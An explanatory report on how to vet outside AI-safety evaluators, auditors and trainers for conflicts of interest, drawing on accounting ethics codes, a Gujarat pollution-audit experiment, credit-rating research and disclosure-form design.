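# Vetting external AI-safety trainers and auditors for conflicts of interest

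## Who assesses and teaches AI developers, and what a conflict of interest is

Vetting an outside AI-safety expert for conflicts of interest means finding out whether money, employment, access or personal ties could bias the expert's work, and deciding what to do about any ties found. Some of these experts are assessors, the people and organisations that audit or evaluate a developer (a company that builds AI models or systems). The others are trainers, who teach the people who do AI-safety or AI-audit work.

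Demand for assessors grew quickly in 2026. In September, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists developers' own reasons to want one: confidence in safety claims, independent methods and extra expertise.

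An evaluator measures what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network, and does not have to compare the result with a standard. An auditor checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and signs a conclusion. This difference matters for vetting because outsiders can hold an auditor to the written criteria, while an evaluator often chooses the tests and so probably has more room to be lenient without anyone noticing. Most outside work so far has been evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 full audits of leading developers, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist, and that most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user.

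### The assessors and the trainers

Andrew Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies.

Specialist non-profits are prominent among the organizations that assess AI developers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology and whether their safeguards work. Transluce, a research non-profit, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. The Forum's main product, listed on Transluce's *Governance* page, is AEF-1, a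 standard and checklist for independent evaluations from December 2025.

Other evaluators charge for their work or answer to investors. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations that commission its evaluations to pay a fair market price. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Goodfire, which became an assessor of OpenAI in November 2026, had raised money from Anthropic the year before.

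Large professional firms are entering the field too. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from the consultancy Accenture, with access like that of employees. Brundage and colleagues expect accounting firms, law firms and security testers to take on parts of the work. Certification firms have been assessing other industries for longer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces Germany's TÜV inspectorates to an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865.

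Governments also evaluate models. The UK's AI Security Institute has built one of the world's largest safety-evaluation teams since November 2023, according to its own *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Brundage and colleagues report that the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found problems that developers fixed before release.

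Who chooses the assessor may matter as much as what sort of organisation it is. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares public bodies, auditors appointed by a public body, auditors selected by the audited company, and a company's internal auditors. An auditor who hopes the company will select it again has a reason to be lenient, while one who hopes a public body will reappoint it has a reason to do good work. Stein and colleagues add that this picture is idealised, since many publicly appointed auditors also sell consulting.

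Much less is on record about trainers. Some teach through fellowships and mentoring. *Michael Chen*, a mentor profile from the research-training programme MATS, introduces a mentor who also advises the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services on AI risk. Holding both roles is not improper, but a vetter would want it written down. Professional associations also want to teach. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported the launch of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which planned a code of conduct, training curricula and eventually a certification programme. Its founders included the heads of BABL AI and Eticas Consulting, two firms that sell audits. People who sell audits know how to do them, but they also have a commercial stake in what new auditors learn to consider a good audit.

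Overlaps like these are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that assessors need expertise, and that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. A vetter who rejected everyone with a past tie to a developer might have few candidates left.

### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias a professional judgement, whether or not it does. The most widely used vocabulary comes from rules for civil servants. The OECD (2003) guidelines for member governments define a conflict as a private interest that could improperly influence how an official performs a public duty. This definition also applies to assessors of AI developers with little change.

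A conflict is actual when a person has the interest and the duty at the same time, as when an evaluator owns shares in a developer and is testing its new model. It is potential when the two do not yet coincide, as when an evaluator owns the shares but has no part in any current assessment. That conflict becomes actual when a manager assigns the evaluator to assess the developer. A conflict is perceived when outsiders believe there is an improper influence but there is none, for example because an old public profile still lists shares that the evaluator sold long ago. The 2003 guidelines call this an "apparent" conflict, and later OECD training slides treat "apparent" and "perceived" as synonyms.

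An actual conflict is not proof of bias. If a private interest has corrupted the work, the OECD prefers the terms "misconduct" or "abuse of office". Declaring a conflict is therefore not an admission of wrongdoing, and a vetter who treats it as one will soon receive fewer declarations. The interest does not have to be financial. The OECD also counts family ties and personal affiliations, and it singles out negotiations over a future job as widely regarded as a conflict. It warns that rules can be too strict to work, or can keep good people away, which is a real danger in a field of a few dozen organisations.

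### Independence in fact and in appearance

Independence is freedom from such ties. IESBA (2025), the international board that writes the accountants' code of ethics, divides it into two parts. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, is the ability to reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that someone's integrity or objectivity had suffered. IFAC's leaflet on the code, *Exploring the IESBA Code*, stresses that the right state of mind is not enough by itself. A practical reason is that nobody can inspect a state of mind, so vetting has to rely mostly on circumstances.

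The imagined third party in IESBA's test need not be an accountant, but understands the job and weighs every relevant fact that the accountant in question knew or could reasonably be expected to know. METR applies a similar test to its own staff. It writes down the full details of a possible conflict and asks whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less.

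In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the critic Joe Bak-Coleman applies that test to the evaluation field as a whole. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities start evaluation organisations, and staff move among all of them. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would accept the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. The expected reply is that particular donors have given away their stakes and particular former employees have sold their shares, which IESBA's informed observer would take into account. Bak-Coleman answers that the problem lies in the structure and in how the public sees it, whatever the individuals have done. The argument does not show that anyone bent a finding, nor does it need to, because it concerns appearance.

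The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that developers should not own or govern the evaluator organisations they embed, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings.

### The five threats

IESBA's code groups threats to independence into five categories. The code binds accountants, so an accounting firm must follow it when doing assurance work for a developer, while a non-profit evaluator is bound only if it chooses to adopt the code. The categories are useful for vetting either one because they cover more than financial conflicts.

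A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest could sway judgement. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR assessed in autumn 2026 how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data the company provided over about 11 weeks. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's own disclosures, notes that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. AEF-1's checklist has a question about staff who work for the developer at the same time. The answer was "No", which was accurate but did not cover the self-interest threat from the job talks.

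Self-review means judging work that one did or advised on. METR is again an example, though a mild one. Its careers page says it helped propose frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to stronger safeguards as their models grow more capable. Most major developers now have such a policy, so when METR assesses a developer's safeguards, it may in part be judging how well its own idea works. The self-review threat is weaker here because the developers wrote their own policies. A consultant who drafted a developer's policy and returned a year later to audit it would face the full threat.

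Long or close relationships create a familiarity threat, which means the assessor becomes too sympathetic to the other side or too ready to accept what it has done. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR appears often here partly because it publishes its ties. A vetter should not favour an evaluator that appears to have fewer conflicts only because it discloses nothing.

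Advocacy is the danger that someone promotes a client's position so far that they become less objective. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its tools in large companies, and Accenture's evaluators now also examine Anthropic from inside. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. If the sales partnership counts as significant business, the arrangement also does not meet the standard in the evaluators' open letter.

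An intimidation threat exists when real or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively, even if nobody makes an explicit threat. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalled evaluators telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and doesn't name the evaluators, so it is weak evidence of how common this fear is, but it shows how the fear of losing access can create such pressure.

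The same circumstance can create several threats. An evaluator's wish to be given access again is also a self-interest threat, because future access benefits the evaluator. Under IESBA's code, the accountant identifies the threats, considers their combined effect, and uses the third-party test to judge whether they are at an acceptable level. If they are not, the accountant must remove the interest, apply a safeguard that reduces the threat, or decline the work.

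### Policy, registration, certification and accreditation

An assessor may point to any of four things as proof of sound vetting, and they differ a good deal in what they prove.

An assessor with a self-declared policy writes its own rules and checks its own compliance. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), for example, rules out pay that depends on the outcome and side grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates, and bars anyone with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned. These are substantial commitments, but readers have only Apollo's word that it keeps them. Self-declaration can still reveal unfavourable facts. In filling in the AEF-1 checklist, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for testing a model and that it got four. Under AEF-1, 20 or more are often necessary.

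Registration puts a name on an official list, such as the evaluator registry that California created by law in September 2026. Whoever keeps such a list may do little or nothing to examine those on it.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a person, organisation or system meets stated requirements. Its usefulness depends on what those requirements cover. In November 2025 Apollo was working towards certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, for the management of AI. Both are worth having, but a reader could not learn from either whether Apollo's evaluators own shares in a developer.

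An accreditation body examines certifying or testing bodies and formally recognises those it finds competent and impartial. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC jointly published standard 42006 for bodies that certify AI management systems, with requirements on impartiality, conflicts of interest and financing (ISO/IEC, 2025).

| | Who checks | What they check | What can slip through |
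|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared policy | The assessor itself | Its conduct against its own rules | Any breach it misses or keeps quiet |
| Registration | The office that keeps the list | Whatever the entry form demands, sometimes very little | Ties that the form leaves out |
| Certification | A certifying body | A person, organisation or system against stated requirements | Anything outside those requirements |
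| Accreditation | An accreditation body | The competence and impartiality of a certifying or testing body | An individual assessor's ties on a particular job |

As of December 2026, there appears to be no certificate that covers only freedom from conflicts of interest. Conflict rules are part of wider schemes. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) includes independence and anti-collusion rules alongside licensing and a code of ethics. CHAI (2025), a health-AI coalition, has a manual for assurance providers whose code of conduct covers conflicts, workplace safety and data integrity. AEF-1 covers both conflicts and the conditions under which evaluators work. A certificate from such a scheme may therefore depend on many checks, only a few of which concern the assessor's ties.

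Specialised accreditation for auditors of leading developers was still a proposal in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended it. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Both efforts concern assessors, and very little exists for trainers, so whoever hires one will mostly have to borrow rules written for auditors.

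Whoever vets an assessor or trainer should first collect and check declarations of interest, because no rule can be applied to a tie that nobody has reported. The next step is to decide which ties disqualify the person or organisation and which can be managed with a safeguard. The contract and method of payment come after that, since they can limit the pressure from the remaining ties but can also create new ones. Certification follows, where a suitable scheme exists, so that someone other than the hirer has examined the arrangement. The last step is to check the whole arrangement against the law of each place where the work will count.

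## How payment and access can bias an assessor's findings

A vetter deciding which ties matter most needs some idea of how, and how much, a tie changes an assessor's findings. Researchers have measured this among pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and accountants, but apparently not among assessors of AI developers. The existing results apply to AI assessors only to the extent that the incentives are similar.

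### The incentive in numbers

Suppose an assessor finds a serious weakness in a developer's safeguards, and can either report it bluntly or describe it as a minor concern. A softer report makes the developer more likely to hire the assessor again. It also carries a risk that someone will find out, and the assessor would then lose money and other clients. An assessor who cared only about money would soften the finding whenever

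*d* × *V* > *p* × *L*

Here *V* is the profit from keeping the client, *d* is how much softening the findings raises the chance of keeping the client, *p* is the chance that someone exposes the softening, and *L* is the loss that exposure would cause.

As an invented example, suppose a contract brings in $200,000 of profit a year. If the chance of renewal is 50% after a blunt report and 90% after a soft one, *d* is 0.4 and the expected gain from softening is $80,000. If the chance of exposure is 5% and exposure would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000, which leaves an expected net gain of $30,000 from softening. Changing these figures one at a time gives a sense of which conditions are dangerous.

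| Situation | Expected gain from softening | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more year of work at stake | $80,000 | $50,000 | Softening pays by $30,000 |
| Five more years of work at stake | $400,000 | $50,000 | Softening pays by $350,000 |
| Rivals are ready to step in, so a blunt report cuts the chance of renewal to 10% | $160,000 | $50,000 | Softening pays by $110,000 |
| The chance of exposure is only 1% | $80,000 | $10,000 | Softening pays by $70,000 |
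| The chance of exposure is 20% | $80,000 | $200,000 | Softening costs $120,000 |

Repeat business has the largest effect here. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the loss would have to exceed $8 million to deter an assessor who expected five more years of work. *V* can also come from shares in the developer, a consulting contract or the hope of a job there.

Competition among assessors can do harm even if every assessor is honest. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) describes "rating shopping", in which a company approaches several rating agencies and hires whichever offers the best rating. This selects for honest mistakes in the company's favour. If five honest assessors each independently have an even chance of erring on the lenient side, the chance that at least one does so is 31 in 32. A developer that could see their likely conclusions in advance would nearly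 always find a lenient assessor, and a check on that assessor's ties would turn up nothing.

When an assessor is unlikely to be caught softening findings, even a small incentive is enough to make it worthwhile. At a 1% chance of exposure, the assessor benefits if softening raises the chance of contract renewal by more than five percentage points.

The model leaves out conscience, and many assessors would presumably turn down $30,000 to mislead the public. It also treats softening findings as a deliberate choice, though assessors often do it without deciding to.

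### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effects of changing these incentives comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 it has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state pollution board. The safeguards looked strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years running, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

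In practice, hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

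Together with the pollution board, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. The experiment covered 2009 and 2010. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
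- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

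Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system without warning their auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, while 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

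The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, though. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

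Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of that drop comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the pollution board mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour where plants expected someone to act on the results.

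The researchers tested the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without re-checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or pass it back to the plant. Re-checks are a weak deterrent if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. When accuracy began to affect pay at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose sharply. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

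So the experiment does not show that pooled funding alone would make AI assessors more truthful, although proposals for such funds resemble one part of it. It also provides little evidence about fields in which nobody can repeat the measurement. A second reading from a chimney ten days later will usually be similar to the first, but an AI developer may have replaced its model by then, and two competent evaluators may disagree about what the same test result means.

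### What credit ratings add

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Standard & Poor's charged investors until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's made the change, it raised its ratings by about a fifth of a category on average, which closed the gap. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

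Jiang and colleagues read the increase as bias, but a later paper, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), argues that a company under contract with an agency also gives it more private information. After the switch to issuer payment, agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. Similarly, an AI developer may tell more to an assessor it has chosen and bound by contract than to one with no ties to it, so an independent assessor could be impartial but badly informed.

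Herpfer and Maturana avoid much of this difficulty by studying loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. The borrower pays for the rating throughout, but the cost of a downgrade varies. Under a credit line that Walt Disney took out in 2005, for example, a cut from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, while a further cut to A- could have raised its annual interest by as much as about $225,000. If agencies ignored their clients' interests, these differences in cost should not affect their rating decisions.

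Credit rating agencies were less likely to downgrade companies that had more to lose from a downgrade. When the cost of a downgrade to the company was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was about 26% lower than average. The effect was stronger for the clients that were potentially most profitable for the agencies, and it persisted when a crash in commodity prices had made some borrowers' troubles obvious to everyone. Better private information doesn't explain this well, because among companies with the same rating, those with more to lose from a downgrade were closer to default.

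Having someone other than the assessed company pay does not necessarily remove the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards what the paying investor would prefer, though less so if the rated company had sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the result. Anyone else who paid for AI assessments, such as a fund, an insurer or a donor, would have preferences too.

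### Bias that nobody chooses

The auditors in Gujarat who reported measurements they had not taken must have known their reports were false. Most professional judgements are less clear-cut, and an assessor making them can favour a client without noticing.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The company was fictional and no auditor's income depended on the answer, but those told the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

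This is a modest effect from one experiment, and a related difference in how the auditors valued the disputed items was not statistically significant. But the setting may have made the auditors unusually careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had just collapsed in a scandal.

A second experiment tested whether money was the cause. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, to act as the buyer or seller of a company or as an adviser to one of them. Each adviser gave the client an opinion, then privately gave the researchers an estimate of the company's value, with a cash reward for coming close to the estimate of a panel of experts. The experts valued the company at $14 million, while sellers' advisers privately estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers'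 advisers $9.8 million. Advisers on a fixed fee were also biased toward their clients, though they had nothing to gain from it. When asked how far their role had shifted their estimates, advisers said less than $1 million on average, much less than the actual gap between their estimates and the experts' figure.

In a third experiment, some advisers spent a few minutes getting to know their clients and others never met them. Meeting the client made no significant difference to the advisers' bias, though the groups were small, so friendship may still matter. Being on a client's side was enough to produce the bias, even when the adviser had never met the client.

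If people cannot see their own bias, neither a fixed fee nor the threat of punishment will fully remove it, and an assessor's sincere assurance of impartiality is weak evidence. This is consistent with the results in Gujarat, where new incentives changed what the same firms reported, because auditors there mostly had to take a measurement and write it down. An AI evaluator also takes some measurements, such as counting how many hacking tasks a model completes, but must also decide which tasks to set, how hard to push the model, and whether a worrying result is a fluke. Better incentives will probably improve the counting more than these decisions.

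### When reputation keeps assessors honest

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of rating agencies, notes that several papers have found that who pays affects the ratings. It also sets out the counterargument from the agencies' defenders that their business depends on investors' trust, so no single fee could be worth risking it.

In the model above, reputation is part of *L* and can be large. Suppose an assessor has 20 clients, each worth $1 million in profit over five years, and gains $400,000, as in the earlier figures, by softening a report for one of them. If exposure would drive away the other 19, even a 5% chance of it means an expected loss of $950,000, which exceeds the gain. With only two clients, the expected loss falls to $50,000, and softening the report becomes profitable. Reputation is therefore a stronger deterrent for assessors who depend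 little on any one client. This is a problem in AI because there are few leading developers and, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, many assessors are small organisations.

Bias also depends on whose opinion the assessor needs. An assessor has one reputation among people who read its reports and another among developers who might hire it, and behaviour that improves one can damage the other. In Gujarat, according to Duflo and colleagues, a reputation for leniency helped an audit firm win work, though they also found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

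Arthur Andersen had a valuable reputation to protect when it audited the energy company Enron in the early 2000s, but it was also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, it ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. The case shows that a famous name does not guarantee an honest audit, though one case cannot show how often reputation fails. Public disgrace does not seem to have reformed the credit rating agencies either. The two largest settled with the US government over inflated ratings that had contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and renewed their commitment to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no evidence that the agencies then became less reluctant to issue downgrades that would cost a client money.

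More competition does not reliably improve assessments. Herpfer and Maturana cite earlier research which found that ratings from Standard & Poor's and Moody's got worse as a third agency, Fitch, competed harder with them. This is a reason to doubt that a larger market of AI assessors would be more honest, though it would also make each assessor easier to replace after a scandal.

*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* makes the best theoretical case for reputation. In its model, reputation keeps ratings sound whichever side pays. The paper places more of the blame for distorted ratings on regulators, who built ratings into their rules. If that is right, compulsory audits could make reputation a weaker check on auditors, because a developer would need an auditor's signature whether or not anyone trusted it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification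 Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Much will then depend on whether the state also checks the quality of those audits.

For reputation to deter lenient findings, outsiders also have to be able to find out who was wrong. When a company defaults on its bonds, the default is public and anyone can look up the company's last rating. An overly lenient finding about an AI model may never come to light, because the developer may replace the model within months or the danger the evaluator played down may rarely occur. The chance of being found out, *p*, is then small, and reputation has little effect until something goes badly wrong.

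### Access as a second currency

A developer can also have a hold over an assessor it doesn't pay. Many AI evaluators take no money from developers, but they cannot do much of their work without access to unreleased models, internal data and staff, which only the developer can provide.

NPR quotes METR's disclosure that its work with non-public models, together with free use of the companies' computing power, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan quoted evaluators who had the same worry, and told Jefferson Public Radio that their worry made her wonder what they were leaving unsaid to keep "access and contracts". Neither account shows that anyone softened a finding, but METR's is a first-hand admission against its own interest.

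In the model, *V* is now the value of future access, which may exceed any fee. Suppose an unpaid evaluator raises $2 million a year from donors, largely because it tests the leading models. If exclusion by one developer would cost it a quarter of that income, *V* is $500,000 a year. With the same 0.4 difference in the chance of readmission, the expected gain from softening its findings is $200,000, more than twice that of the paid assessor in the first example. The evaluator also cannot easily replace the lost access. An accountant who loses one client can audit another, but only the developer that excluded the evaluator can provide its own unreleased models.

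Refusing fees solves only part of the problem. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the developer controls the terms whether or not it pays the evaluator. They say developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, what becomes public and how to interpret it.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the independence of 12 African evaluation projects. They distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over its resources, such as computing power, funding and access to models. No project that controlled only the design achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which requires that an evaluator be able to test a model adversarially without putting its resources at risk. They did not test whether dependent evaluators reported more favorable findings.

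Adan and colleagues' way of classifying support is still useful for vetting. They treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will. They treat free credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them at will. A vetter looking at an unpaid assessor could ask who can withdraw each form of support, how quickly, and whether they would have to give a reason.

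Control over access can also bias an honest evaluator's results, in a way that a declaration of interests would not reveal. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. An evaluator with too little time will find fewer problems, and a careless reader may take the short list as good news.

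Some incentives counter the pressure to soften findings. A developer that uses an evaluation to fix its model before release has a reason to want to hear about the model's flaws. If it shut out a well-known evaluator after a critical report, the evaluator could embarrass it by saying so publicly. An evaluator that seemed beholden to developers might also lose its donors. How far these incentives offset the pressure is unknown, and they probably protect well-known evaluators better than obscure ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power".

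### The missing measurement in AI

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether payment, access or personal ties make AI assessors more lenient. The existing literature mostly argues that they could. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for what an audit report should disclose, warns that auditors with financial ties may feel pressure to produce favourable results, and asks them to explain how they were selected and paid. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar worry about private companies that rank AI models, since developers might spend heavily with them in the hope of a better ranking. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither paper measures how often such bias occurs.

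The nearest statistical work is on research papers. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) found that AI papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations and rely more on recent work and on a narrower set of sources. This suggests that company funding is associated with differences in what researchers read and cite, but it does not show whether a funded assessor would overlook a dangerous result.

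Such a study would be hard to do for AI evaluation. The researchers in Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a second set of measurements to compare with the first. There are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations and a handful of leading developers, and much of the evidence is confidential. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

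The evaluators' open letter on embedding proposes that developers give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. If groups with different ties to a developer tested the same model under the same conditions, researchers could compare how severe their findings were. A few comparisons would prove little, because evaluators also differ in skill and method, but comparisons over several years could begin to show whether groups with closer ties were consistently more lenient.

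## Collecting and checking declarations of interest

Vetting or comparing assessors requires a record of their ties, which published evaluation reports have seldom supplied. *Audit Cards* examined 20 reports published by developers and outside assessors between 2023 and 2025 on leading AI systems. It scored how fully each report covered nine kinds of context, on a scale from 0 to 2. The lowest average, 0.15, was for "integrity", meaning how the assessors were chosen and paid.

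Only three of the 20 reports gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. All three came from developers, and they mostly described the people who had provided human scores to compare with the model's, not the core auditing team. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes gave no such details. Twelve of the 20 described the assessors' expertise, but only three described their background, which is where a past job at a developer would probably appear.

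These scores only measure reporting, so an assessor who scored zero may have had no conflicts. The sample ends in February 2025, ten months before the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, and some evaluators have disclosed much more since then. There seems to be no later count. Official guidance gave assessors little reason to report their ties, since only 8 of the 21 governance frameworks in the same study required or recommended reporting on integrity.

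### What the form should ask

The organisation and each person on the assessment should fill in separate forms, because their conflicts of interest can differ. An evaluator may own a developer's shares while working for an organisation that refuses developers' money, or may have no personal ties but work for an organisation that depends on one developer's free credits.

| Subject | The organisation | Each person |
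|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees, grants, investments and reimbursed costs from any developer, and the share of income each represents | Pay, consulting fees, speaking fees, prizes and travel |
| Free use | Free model use, computing credits and early access, with their value and who can withdraw them | Any access or credits that the public does not get |
| Ownership | Shares it holds in developers, and stakes that developers or their investors hold in it | Shares, options and promised shares |
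| Jobs | Staff who have come from a developer or are leaving for one | Past jobs, applications, informal approaches and offers |
| Advice | Policies, tests or safeguards it helped a developer design | Advisory roles, paid or unpaid |
| Personal ties | Ties between its directors and a developer's leaders | Jobs and shares of partners, household members and close family, and close friendships |
| Donors | Gifts from people who work for, founded or invested in a developer | Grants or fellowships from the same people |
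| Promises of silence | Secrecy clauses that cover the relationship itself | Non-disparagement and secrecy agreements |

METR gets free use of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others, which a form that covered only money would miss. The form should require the list price of that use, so that a reader can compare it with a fee.

Even a small shareholding can matter when added to payments from the same company. Many American research organisations follow a federal rule for publicly funded health research, which RAND applies through its *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026). Under Simulations Plus' version, *Disclosure & Management of Financial Conflicts of Interest, PHS Research Awards*, a researcher with an interest in a publicly traded company adds the payments received from it in the past 12 months to the present value of any shares in it.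 The total is significant if it exceeds $5,000, so $3,000 in consulting fees and $2,500 in shares would be significant together, though neither would be alone. MIT (2017) also includes sponsored travel in the total from one company.

UK Biobank (2025), which runs a large store of health data for researchers, sets no minimum value for declarations, so its people must declare any shareholding, however small. That rule suits AI assessors better than a minimum would. Shares or options in a private developer may have no reliable price, and an evaluator who had to value them before deciding whether to declare them could make an honest mistake. A form can still leave out diversified funds, since almost anyone with a pension would otherwise have something to report. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI-safety work, excludes index and mutual funds from its rules on personal investments but includes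 individual stocks and bets on a prediction market. The inclusion of bets is worth copying, because an evaluator who has tested an unreleased model could profit from a wager on how good it is.

Questions about jobs should cover possible future jobs as well as past ones. AEF-1's question about staff who also work for the developer did not cover the discussions between Anthropic and one of METR's evaluators about a job. Asking only about job offers would also be too narrow, since an evaluator's judgement may shift long before an offer arrives.

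Advisory work is easy to leave out of a declaration because much of it is unpaid. The *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) lists METR's continuing support for companies writing frontier safety policies. Anyone who asks METR to judge one of those policies should know which companies it helped and how much.

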